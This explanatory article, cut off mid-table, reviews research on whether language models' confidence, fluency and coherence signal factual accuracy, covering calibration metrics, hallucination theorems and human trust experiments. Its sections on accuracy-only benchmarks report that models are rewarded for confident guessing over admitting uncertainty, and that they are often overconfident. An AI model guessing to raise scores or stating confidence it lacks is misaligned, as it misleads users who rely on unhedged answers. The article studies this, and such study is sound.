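# Language models' confidence, fluency and coherence as signs of factual accuracy

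## What do confidence, fluency, coherence and correctness mean, and how are they measured?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, and many people now ask them factual questions. Readers often cannot check an answer immediately, so they judge it by how well it reads, how sure it sounds and whether its parts fit together. Developers have automated some of these judgments. A coherence monitor, for example, flags contradiction, disagreement or instability in a model's output without consulting outside evidence. How closely each of these signs correlates with accuracy is an empirical question, and studying it requires defining and measuring each one separately.

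### One false answer, four properties

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked several chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", completed in 2002 at Carnegie Mellon University. Only the university is correct. Kalai finished in 2001, with a dissertation on probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning.

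The reply is fluent. Fluency is how well formed, natural and easy to read a text is, and a person can judge it without ever having heard of Kalai.

The answer also sounds confident, although GPT-4o reported no stated confidence. Stated confidence, which research papers often call verbalized confidence, is the certainty that a model reports, in words or numbers, about its own answer. GPT-4o gave the title without a "probably" or an "I think", and most readers take a missing hedge as assurance. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) classes hedging, refusals and expressions of doubt as behavioural signals, separate from confidence that a model has been asked to report.

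A set of statements is coherent if they support and don't contradict one another. Nothing in the reply conflicts, and the title it gives suits a computer scientist who works on machine learning. But whether an answer counts as coherent depends on which statements it is compared with. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, an article about the same research, reports that a widely used chatbot gave three different titles for the dissertation, all of them false. The contradiction appears only when the titles are compared.

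A statement is factually correct if it matches how the world is, as established by evidence outside the model's output. In the dissertation example, that evidence is the university's record. Correctness applies to single claims, and GPT-4o's one sentence contains a true claim about the university and false ones about the year and the title. Researchers who want one verdict per answer therefore need a rule. Kalai and colleagues count a response as an error if it contains at least one falsehood. A program usually compares answers to short questions with a reference answer and checks computer code by running tests. Automatic scoring can also be wrong; Cacioli (2026) had to recompute an entire analysis in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* after discovering that the scorer rejected right answers when the model had put them inside a longer sentence.

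A reply like GPT-4o's is a hallucination, a plausible statement by a model that is false or unsupported. The definition in OpenAI's article requires the statement to be false, while another common definition requires only that it lack grounding in the training data or the prompt.

### How a model produces text, and what an outsider can observe

A model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the steps:

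p(answer | question) = p(token 1 | question) × p(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

The product of an answer's token probabilities shrinks as the answer gets longer. If the model assigns each token a probability of 0.9, the product is 0.66 for four tokens and 0.12 for twenty. Researchers often correct for length by taking the T-th root of the product, where T is the number of tokens, which gives 0.9 in both cases.

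In pretraining, developers adjust a language model to assign high probability to the text of a very large corpus by minimising the average of −log p(x) over the training texts x. This objective has no term for whether a sentence is true, so it favours true statements only to the extent that the corpus contains them and the model picks up the regularities behind them. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences, and adjust the language model until its answers score well. Direct preference optimization uses the comparisons without a separate reward model. Both methods train the model to give answers people prefer, and preference overlaps with correctness only where raters can recognise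 a correct answer and care about correctness. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mentions that reward models might favour confident responses, in which case training could make a model sound surer without making it right more often.

An outsider can draw on five sources of evidence about a given answer, and they differ in the access they require.

Researchers can always see an answer's text, but they need a key to turn its wording into a confidence score. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) built one from psychological studies of how people interpret expressions of certainty. It lists 115 expressions, each with a value averaged over about 336 human ratings, from 0.0 for "impossible" through 0.50 for "tossup" to 0.99 for "definite". If an answer contains several of these expressions, they average the values. The values reflect how people interpret each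 phrase, and a model that uses the phrase may be right more or less often than its value implies.

Measuring stated confidence requires only a prompt. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask the model to pick one of four options and give a probability from 0 to 100 that the choice is right. Abstentions, which include refusals and answers such as "I don't know", complicate the scoring. *Confidence Bench* treats a refusal as a random choice at 25%, because dropping refusals would inflate the scores of models that refuse most on hard questions. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a bad stated number may mean that the model has no usable information about its own uncertainty, or that it has some but the number reflects it poorly.

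A language model computes a probability for every token in its answer, but commercial providers often withhold these probabilities. They are also hard to interpret as confidence in a fact, because a model may spread its probability over many phrasings of one correct answer, so that each phrasing has a low probability. Cacioli calls the average log-probability of an answer's tokens a fluency measure, since it reflects how the model tends to word things as well as the quality of the answer.

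Someone without special access to a model can ask it the same question many times and measure how much the answers agree, though this takes more computation than asking once. Only someone who can run the model's weights can read its internal activations, which are the numbers it computes while producing each token.

The same model can show high confidence on one of these signals and low confidence on another, so a claim about whether "the model's confidence" goes with accuracy is incomplete unless the signal is specified.

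### Calibration and discrimination

To compare a signal with correctness, researchers need a confidence score p and a verdict y for each answer, where p is between 0 and 1, and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. They use these to compute two properties.

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A calibrated model gets 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence right. Similarly, when a calibrated weather forecaster predicts a 30% chance of rain, it should rain on about 30% of those days.

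Discrimination is how well a score ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, however high or low the scores are overall. Authors with a background in psychology call it metacognitive sensitivity.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration. The analyst sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, with each bin weighted by its size:

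ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) use ten bins of equal width and an eleventh for answers with exactly 100% confidence. They also report overconfidence, mean confidence minus accuracy, because the absolute value doesn't show whether confidence is too high or too low.

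The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, and lower is better:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

The Brier score rewards honest reporting. Suppose an answer has a true chance q of being right and the model states a probability of p. The expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on p, so the model minimizes the expected penalty by stating p = q.

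AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the chance that a score ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One can compute it by counting pairs, and *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) spells out that ties earn half credit:

AUROC = (pairs with the right answer scored higher + ½ × tied pairs) / (right answers × wrong answers)

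Two small cases show how far these measures can diverge. Both involve 100 answers, of which 90 are right.

| | Every answer at 90% | Right answers at 99%, wrong ones at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 90% | 98.6% |
| ECE, bins of width 0.1 | 0 | 0.086 |
| Brier score | 0.0900 | 0.0903 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1.0 |

If a model gives 90% confidence to each of 100 answers and 90 are right, all the answers fall into one bin, where confidence equals accuracy, so calibration is perfect. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives 900 pairs, all tied, so discrimination is at chance and the confidence scores don't help a reader find the ten errors. Cacioli compares a nearly identical example with a model that has 80% accuracy and reports 95% confidence when right and 60% when wrong. That model has a worse ECE but is much more useful.

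If a model gives 99% confidence to its right answers and 95% to its wrong ones, every right answer ranks above every wrong one. A cut-off at 97% would remove all the errors and nothing else. But a reader who takes the 95% at face value would expect nineteen out of twenty of those answers to be right, when none are. Servajean and Servajean (2026) make the same point in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, using confidence levels of 100% and 99%.

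The ECE of 0.086 in this case depends partly on the choice of bins. Both confidence levels fall between 90% and 100%, so the calculation pools them and compares the average confidence of 98.6% with the accuracy of 90%. Bins narrow enough to separate the two levels would give 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.104 for the same answers. The Brier scores are perhaps more instructive. They differ only in the fourth decimal place, although one signal ranks the answers perfectly and the other cannot rank them at all. This is possible because the Brier score combines calibration and discrimination in one number, so a weakness in one can offset a strength in the other.

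Whether confidence tracks correctness involves two questions: whether the score matches the probability that an answer is right (calibration), and whether it separates right answers from wrong ones (discrimination). According to Servajean and Servajean, users misread a poorly calibrated score and learn nothing from one that doesn't discriminate. Which failure matters more depends on the use. Someone deciding whether to act on a single answer, knowing the harm a wrong one would cause, needs an accurate probability, while an editor with time to check fifty claims out of a thousand needs only a good ranking. Poor calibration is also easier to repair. If a model gives 99% to right answers and 95% to wrong ones, an analyst with enough checked answers from the same kind of question could relabel those scores as "right" and "wrong" and have an excellent signal. Relabelling can't help if the model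 gives every answer 90%.

### Why the base rate matters

The base rate is the share of claims that are false before anyone applies a monitor. In both cases above it was 10%.

A calibration figure describes a model on a particular set of questions, and calibration measured at one base rate may not hold at another. If the signal that always reports 90% is used on harder questions, of which the model gets only 60% right, the ECE rises from 0 to 0.30 even though the model hasn't changed. Real signals usually respond somewhat to difficulty, but Michael and colleagues cite an older finding from research on human judgement that difficulty affects accuracy more directly than confidence.

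The Brier score also has to be interpreted in light of overall accuracy. If a signal assigns every answer a confidence equal to the overall accuracy a, its Brier score is a(1 − a), which is 0.09 at 90% accuracy and 0.25 at 50%. ffrench-Constant and colleagues use the same arithmetic for their baseline, in which random guesses among four options, each given 25% confidence, score 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. A Brier score of 0.09 is therefore good on hard questions, but on easy ones it may come from a signal that can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

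A signal can get a high AUROC just because the test mixes easy and hard questions. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 easy questions right and 10 of 100 hard ones, and the signal is 90% on every easy question and 10% on every hard one. The signal is perfectly calibrated, and its AUROC over the whole test is 0.90. Within each group, however, its AUROC is only 0.5, because it separates easy questions from hard ones but gives no information about which answers in a group are right. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) simulates a similar score, which depends on the question's difficulty and ignores the answer. That score has a perfect ECE, a Brier score of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.83.

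A change in the base rate of errors does not affect the AUROC if the scores of right and wrong answers are each distributed as before. But as errors become rarer, a larger share of the answers that a monitor flags will be correct.

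## Why can a model write fluently about things it has wrong, and how do readers respond?

Nearly every sentence in a training corpus provides evidence about spelling and grammar, because the same patterns recur everywhere. Once a model has learned those patterns, it can apply them in sentences nobody has written before. A private person's birthday can't be inferred from patterns in other text, and it may appear in one obituary or nowhere. But the corpus contains many sentences about other people's birthdays, and the model learns from these what such a sentence looks like. It can therefore complete "She was born on" with a well-formed date whether or not the corpus contained the right one.

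Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Kalai's birthday as a day and month, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01". All three answers were in the requested format but wrong, because his birthday is in autumn.

### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) turns this observation into a theorem about pretrained models. *Innovation* (Das and Srivastava, 2026) restates the theorem's set-up. A source of text, such as Wikipedia, produces statements with various probabilities, and any statement with a nonzero probability counts as a fact. The training corpus is a sample of n statements from that source. The missing mass is the probability that the source's next statement is not in the corpus.

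Nobody can observe the missing mass directly, but an estimator that goes back to Alan Turing approximates it as the share of training statements that appear exactly once. If you remove a statement at random, it will be missing from the rest of the corpus only if it appeared once. The share of statements that appear once is therefore about the rate at which a fresh statement would be new.

With probability at least 1 − α, the theorem gives

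hallucination rate ≥ missing mass − miscalibration − K(n + 1) / (α|U|)

where K is the largest number of facts the source could contain and |U| is the number of plausible statements absent from the corpus. The last term is small if false statements vastly outnumber facts. Suppose the missing mass is 20%. A calibrated model gives unseen statements, taken together, about as much probability as the source does, so about 20% of what it produces is absent from the corpus. It has no way to tell which unseen statements are facts, and since almost all of them are false, almost all of that 20% is false too.

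In this theorem, calibration concerns how often the model produces a statement, not how often it is right. The model is calibrated if, for all the statements to which it assigns a given probability, the source's average probability is the same.

The theorem unrealistically assumes that the model receives no prompt, that every training statement is true, and that truth just means the source could have produced the statement. Training on false statements would presumably lead to more errors, since a model can also repeat mistakes from its corpus. The most important assumption is that, given the corpus, all unseen statements are equally likely to be facts. This is reasonable for strangers' birthdays but false for arithmetic, where a model that has learned to add can get an unseen sum right. The theorem therefore applies to arbitrary facts, not to everything a model might be asked.

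Das and Srivastava asked whether a model could avoid hallucination by giving up calibration. They answer using a simpler property, innovation, which is the probability a model gives to statements outside its training data. If the training data are all true, a model that hallucinates must be innovating. They prove that, under Kalai and Vempala's sparsity and equal-likelihood assumptions, with high probability a model that innovates also hallucinates, even if it is badly calibrated. Without a further assumption, Kalai and Vempala's bound weakens as the training set grows and eventually becomes uninformative, which leaves open the possibility that a big enough corpus would solve the problem. Das and Srivastava's bounds don't depend on the size of the training set.

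### From classifying statements to generating them

The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues covers prompts and "I don't know" answers, which the earlier theorem left out, and also explains other kinds of error. Its main idea is that generating valid text is at least as hard as recognising it.

Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible errors. Build a test in which half the items are real training texts and half are errors drawn at random from E. Then use the language model as a classifier, which accepts a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. If err is the rate at which the model generates errors and err_iiv is the classifier's error rate on the "is it valid?" test, then

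err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ is the difference between the total probability the model assigns to the accepted texts and the total the training source assigns to them, which makes it a weak measure of miscalibration.

The proof covers both kinds of classifier mistake. Any error the classifier wrongly accepts has a probability above 1/|E| under the model, so the model generates these errors at least as often as a random draw from E would pick one. The classifier may also wrongly reject valid texts that make up a share m of the training distribution. If δ is small, the model also puts about m of its own probability on rejected texts. Each rejected text has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so valid texts can account for at most |V|/|E| of that, and errors make up the rest. Adding the model's probability on accepted errors to its probability on rejected errors gives the bound. The factor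 of 2 appears because valid texts and errors each make up half the test.

A good model easily tells "Greetings" from "Greatings", so err_iiv is close to zero for spelling and the bound permits a model that makes no spelling errors. No classifier can do much better than chance on birthdays missing from the training data. Each person has 364 wrong dates and only two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is also tiny and the bound is high. Kalai and colleagues recover the earlier result that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. The capitals of countries appear many times in the training data, and models rarely get them wrong.

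Rarity is only one cause of a high err_iiv, the rate at which a model misclassifies statements as valid or invalid. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The fact isn't obscure, but the model receives the word as tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K" instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. A better model can remove errors of this sort, but it still can't work out a birthday that isn't in its data.

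Kalai and colleagues themselves raise the main objection to reading either result as a proof that hallucination is inevitable. A program with a database of questions and answers, a calculator and the reply "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. It would also be badly calibrated in the theorem's sense, because it would not reproduce the distribution of ordinary text. Pretraining favors calibration. If δ isn't zero, scaling the probabilities of all accepted texts up or down by a common factor lowers the training loss, so a flexible enough model tends to end up with a small δ. Post-training uses other objectives and need not keep δ small. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the journal version of the argument, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) accept that a model adjusted to avoid hallucination should be poorly calibrated.

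The theorems therefore explain why pretrained models produce fluent falsehoods, but they do not explain why finished assistants still do. An assistant can always abstain instead. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) points out that a system that abstains on every input trivially avoids hallucination but answers nothing.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Most of these tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess might earn the point and can't score lower than "I don't know", so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty.

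A penalty changes this. If a right answer earns 1 point, abstention earns 0 and an error costs L points, the expected score of a guess is p − (1 − p)L. This is above zero only if p > L/(1 + L). With L = 3, the threshold is 75%. (The 2025 preprint lists a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its own formula gives 3, as does the journal article.)

| Chance that the guess is right | Expected score, right-or-wrong grading | Expected score, errors cost 3 |
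|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −2.60 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. On average, it gains a fraction of a point under right-or-wrong grading but loses 2.99 points under the penalty.

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined grade answers as simply right or wrong. The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point rubric, but it may still score "I don't know" below an answer that contains hallucinations. The researchers propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and otherwise abstain.

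The 2026 article tries this on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, many of them obscure; one asks in which years Santa Anna was vice president. The researchers compared plain answers from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary grading the safeguard reduced errors but also reduced accuracy, so a developer chasing the headline number would reject it. When the question stated the scoring rule, the safeguard scored higher for every model at every penalty. (With no penalty the model could not abstain, so the safeguard picked the better of its two answers.)

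The same experiment shows that these models were far from guessing only when it would raise their expected score. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, although the question included the rule. They would have scored higher by never answering. A negative score at a penalty of 3 also means that fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were right.

This evidence shows which methods a scoreboard favours, but not how much of the guessing in current assistants comes from developers following scoreboards. Kalai and colleagues describe the comparison as uncontrolled, with default settings and no adjustment for cost. A stated penalty can help only if the model has some usable estimate of p.

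### How length and wording affect trust

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) measured how well readers can judge a model's answer from its text alone. The researchers showed 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, along with a model's answer and explanation for every question, and asked for the probability that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 or PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions from an academic test, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers also computed each model's confidence from its token probabilities, which participants never saw.

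With the models' ordinary explanations, readers overestimated accuracy on the multiple-choice questions and barely separated right answers from wrong ones. Readers' AUROC was 0.59 for GPT-3.5, 0.60 for PaLM2 and 0.59 for GPT-4o, while the models' internal confidence reached 0.75, 0.75 and 0.78 on the same questions. The explanations therefore left out most of the information the models had about which answers to doubt. Readers also had little knowledge of their own to rely on. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model answers they rejected were right 39% of the time.

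In a second experiment, 179 of the participants saw explanations in nine styles, which combined three levels of certainty ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure", "I am sure") with three lengths. Depending on the model, the median length was 64 to 115 words for the long versions and 24 to 34 for the short ones. The shortest versions gave only the answer and the expression of certainty, with a median of about 9 words. Readers trusted surer wording more, with strong statistical support for every model. They also trusted answers with long explanations more than those with short ones, and trusted answers with no explanation least. The extra text did not help them find the errors. AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the researchers' analysis found moderate evidence that length had no effect on this measure.

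The size of the overestimate in this study may not carry over to everyday use. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions that spread the models' confidence evenly from low to high, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Someone used to a chatbot that handles ordinary questions well would look overconfident on such a set. This mix of easy and hard questions also raises the models' AUROC. The effect of length is more reliable, since each question appeared about equally often in each style.

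Steyvers and colleagues then asked whether readers would judge answers better if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. They kept only the ratings in which it did, such as those for "I am not sure" on a low-confidence answer, and found that readers' calibration and discrimination both improved. This result is a simulation from existing responses, since no participant used a system that matched its wording to its confidence. People who know that a system's hedges are informative might respond to them more strongly, or might start to ignore answers without hedges.

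In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked a similar question of people reading answers from a newer model, DeepSeek-R1. They recruited high-school graduates, who could follow a solution to an Indian engineering entrance problem but usually couldn't check it. Each participant saw eight problems, four with a right answer and four with a wrong one, and earned a bonus for each correct verdict. Each of the five conditions had 25 participants. The table gives the reported share of right answers accepted and the reported overall accuracy; the share of wrong answers accepted follows from those two figures.

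| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Argument that the answer is right | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues found that showing people the full reasoning trace led to as many correct verdicts as showing them a two-sided explanation, because the trace raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong ones by only 2. These results support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations persuade without informing, and that only arguments on both sides improve people's judgement. The two-sided explanation differed in making people reject more wrong answers, but this finding is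 tentative. Each acceptance rate rests on about 100 judgements, so chance alone could easily shift it by 5 points, and people accepted wrong answers only 6 points less often with the two-sided explanation than with no explanation.

Displaying a confidence score is a more direct remedy. Palod and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Zhang and others on an older, task-specific type of AI system. The score brought users' trust into line with the system's accuracy but did not improve their decisions. Users could not tell which outputs with the same score were right and which were wrong. People can use a score to decide when to look more closely, but looking helps little if they have no other source of knowledge.

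Two recent experiments suggest that warnings and evidence change readers' trust in a model more easily than their reliance on it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) separates trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is what people do. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), information about the risks of using language models for health questions lowered trust on every scale, but participants' confidence that they could decide when to rely on a model stayed similarly high in all five conditions. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 people answered questions about research papers with an interface that set out the evidence for each claim. They reported less trust in the model than with an ordinary interface (a medium-sized effect, d = 0.44), but their reliance on it did not change significantly. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a modest change.

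According to research reviewed in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, links to sources can help readers identify wrong answers, but citations can also raise trust when the cited material gives weak support. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites a global survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees said they relied on AI output without verifying its accuracy.

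### Processing fluency and judged truth

Psychologists were studying the same tendency long before chatbots. Processing fluency is the ease a person feels in taking something in. Unlike the fluency of a text, it is a property of the reader's experience, but well-formed writing is one of the things that produce it. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, review the evidence that people take this ease as a sign of truth.

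The best-known example of fluency making claims seem truer is the illusory truth effect. In a 1977 experiment by Hasher and colleagues, people rated statements they had already heard as more likely to be true than new ones. Begg and colleagues (1992) told participants that one of two speakers always said false things. Participants later judged that speaker's statements true more often than statements they had never heard. Legibility can have a similar effect without repetition. Reber and Schwarz (1999) displayed claims such as "Osorno is in Chile" in different colours, and people more often judged them true when the colour stood out strongly from the background than when it stood out moderately. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000) got a similar result with rhyme. "Birds of a feather flock together" seemed truer to people than "Birds of a feather flock conjointly".

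Reber and Unkelbach defend the habit, up to a point. By Bayes' theorem,

p(true | fluent) = p(fluent | true) p(true) / [p(fluent | true) p(true) + p(fluent | false) p(false)]

They consider only statements that a person has met before and assume that exposure makes true and false ones equally fluent. Then p(true | fluent) equals p(true), the share of true statements among those the person has met. If that share is above one half, believing fluent statements is more accurate than guessing. In one experiment, people judged about 60% of repeated statements true. If 90% of such statements are true, readers who judge them true at that rate are right 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of the time.

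The argument establishes less than it may seem to, because when the two conditional probabilities are equal, fluency doesn't help people pick out the false statements among those they have met. In the same example, someone who ignored fluency and believed everything would be right 90% of the time, because 90% of the statements are true.

Whether model output meets the base-rate condition, that most statements are true, depends on the questions. It surely does for the capitals of countries. It doesn't for OpenAI's o4-mini on SimpleQA, where Kalai and colleagues report an error rate above three quarters. If a reader judged 60% of those answers true, regardless of whether they were, fewer than 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 45% of the verdicts would be right, which is worse than chance. For the four later models, which got under 75% of their answers right when the penalty for a wrong answer was 3,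 the same calculation gives less than 55%. A person who moves from common knowledge to obscure details in one conversation goes from questions where the condition holds to questions where it fails, with no change in how the prose reads.

Reber and Unkelbach also give a reason to expect true statements to be more fluent in ordinary life. The Great Pyramid has one true height and countless false ones, so people should meet the true figure more often than any particular false one. This reasoning mostly doesn't apply to a language model. Its answers are easy to read largely because of their grammar and familiar structure, which are the same whether a figure appeared a thousand times in its corpus or the model made it up. Reber and Unkelbach concede that when a statement is easy to process because of similarity of structure, that ease need not indicate truth.

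In the first two of the five experiments in *Truth feels easy*, participants found true statements easier to read than false ones. But that research concerns statements that people already know to be true or false, and someone who asks a chatbot an unfamiliar question doesn't already know whether the answer is true.

People can unlearn the habit of treating ease of reading as a sign of truth. Unkelbach (2007) trained people on statements of known truth in which all the easily legible ones were false, and they later judged hard-to-read statements true more often. *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information* found that repeated items seemed more fake as well as more true, and attributes this to people interpreting the cue by what they have learned from their surroundings. Unkelbach's participants could relearn what the cue meant because they knew which training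 statements were false, but chatbot users who don't check the answers get no such feedback.

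## How often is a model right when it says it is sure?

A user who asks a model how confident it is and gets an answer of 90% would naturally expect nine in ten such answers to be right. Michael and colleagues tested this on 11 models released in 2024 and 2025. They preregistered the study, committing to a set of analyses in advance. On average, the models reported 88% confidence in the answers they preferred and got 79% of them right.

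These levels depend on the mix of questions. If each of the study's 6,298 questions counts equally, the per-model results give about 81% confidence and 72% accuracy. The average gap is nine points with either weighting, but the models were far too sure on some question sets and not sure enough on others.

### Hard questions and easy ones

On most of the six question sets, the prompt told the model to reason briefly, answer, and give a probability that the answer was right. In HaluEval, each question comes with an answer, and the model only had to rate that answer. About half of these answers are deliberately false. The averages below are calculated from the paper's results for each of the 11 models.

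| Question set | Task | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT-EN | Reading comprehension from a US college entrance test | 82% | 94% | −12 |
| SciQ | Science questions | 91% | 96% | −5 |
| LifeEval | Predicting age at death | 61% | 53% | +7 |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 92% | 82% | +10 |
| HaluEval | Rating supplied answers | 69% | 52% | +17 |
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from a US law school entrance test | 84% | 59% | +25 |

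The models were underconfident on the two sets where they got more than 90% right and overconfident on the rest. Psychologists have documented the same pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. The simplest explanation is the finding, mentioned earlier, that difficulty affects accuracy more than confidence. Suppose confidence falls by half a point for every point of accuracy lost. A model that is well calibrated on questions it gets 90% right will then be 70% confident on questions it gets 50% right, which makes it 20 points overconfident.

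Averages over models also hide large differences. On the logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o3 and two Gemini models got 95% to 97% right, while the other seven models got 29% to 45%. A single confidence figure would not have shown a reader which group a model was in. GPT-4o reported 86% confidence on average and got 36% right, whereas o3 reported 82% and got 97% right. The set is small because the researchers kept only the 86 puzzles, out of 230, that every model had answered in a readable format.

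Question sets differ in many ways besides difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to vary difficulty alone. The prompt gives a person's sex and an age that the person has already reached, and asks the model to guess the age at death. It then asks how likely the guess is to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Nobody needs to wait for the person to die, because US government life tables supply the exact probability. For a guess k, a margin of r years, a minimum age a and a sex s,

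p(k, r | a, s) = Σ S(i) × q(i), summed over ages i from k − r to k + r

where q(i) is the chance that someone of that sex who reaches age i dies at that age, and S(i) is the chance that someone who has reached age a survives to age i. The best possible guess gives the highest probability that anyone could achieve on that question, and the researchers define difficulty as 1 minus that maximum.

With a margin of one year, the models' mean stated confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, their stated confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. The true probability rose by 82 points from the hardest level to the easiest, but stated confidence rose by only 46. The questions included the margin, so ignorance of their difficulty cannot explain this failure.

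LifeEval also measures the ability to answer separately from the ability to judge the answer. Ten of the 11 models scored between 53% and 55%, close to the ceiling of 56.8%, yet their mean confidence ranged from 50% to 80%. The five reasoning models, which developers train to write out intermediate steps before answering, were much better calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.037 against 0.150 for the six ordinary chat models. The correlation between stated confidence and the true probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the others. Claude Haiku 3 did worst, reporting almost the same confidence whatever the margin.

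Some of this advantage may come from memory, since the life tables are public. An automated judge found clear use of specific table values in about 71% of the LifeEval answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of those from o3. On answers without any sign of the tables, the average ECE was 0.044 for reasoning models and 0.133 for chat models, but that comparison includes only 35 to 45 answers from each of the three models that used the tables most. Claude Sonnet 3.7 provides firmer evidence because it almost never used the tables and still had an ECE of 0.037 on the 692 answers that showed no sign of them.

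The advantage is also much smaller on questions closer to what people ask chatbots. Averaged across models, the paper's results give an ECE of about 0.10 for reasoning models and 0.12 for chat models on BoolQ, and 0.06 and 0.07 on SciQ. On HaluEval, the worst of the 11 models was a reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 4, which gave the supplied answers 96% confidence on average when only 52% were right. Intermediate steps can help a model work out a probability from facts about mortality, but reasoning may do little to help it judge whether a fact it only partly recalls is right.

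Michael and colleagues could compare stated confidence with token probability for GPT-4o and two Llama models, and in most cases stated confidence was slightly better calibrated. They warn that the comparison is biased against token probability, because once a model's written reasoning has named option C, the token "C" is almost certain to follow, however doubtful the reasoning was.

### Newer models on a test built to expose overconfidence

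ffrench-Constant and colleagues published Confidence Bench in July 2026, with models up to Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. It has 200 multiple-choice questions, which the lead author wrote by hand and keeps private so that developers cannot train on them. They fall into four groups of 50. Spatial questions ask, for instance, where a marble ends up after someone turns over a mug with a hole in it. Mathematics questions need several exact steps. Word-lookup questions ask for details such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel. "Unknowable" questions concern facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026.

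The 15 entries include GPT-5 at three settings for how long it reasons, so there are 13 distinct models. Each answered every question three times. Brier scores ranged from 0.103 to 0.367, and five entries did worse than the random-guessing baseline of 0.1875.

That baseline doesn't account for each entry's accuracy, which also affects the Brier score. The last column gives a fairer comparison, with the score each entry would have received if it had given every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy.

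| Entry | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
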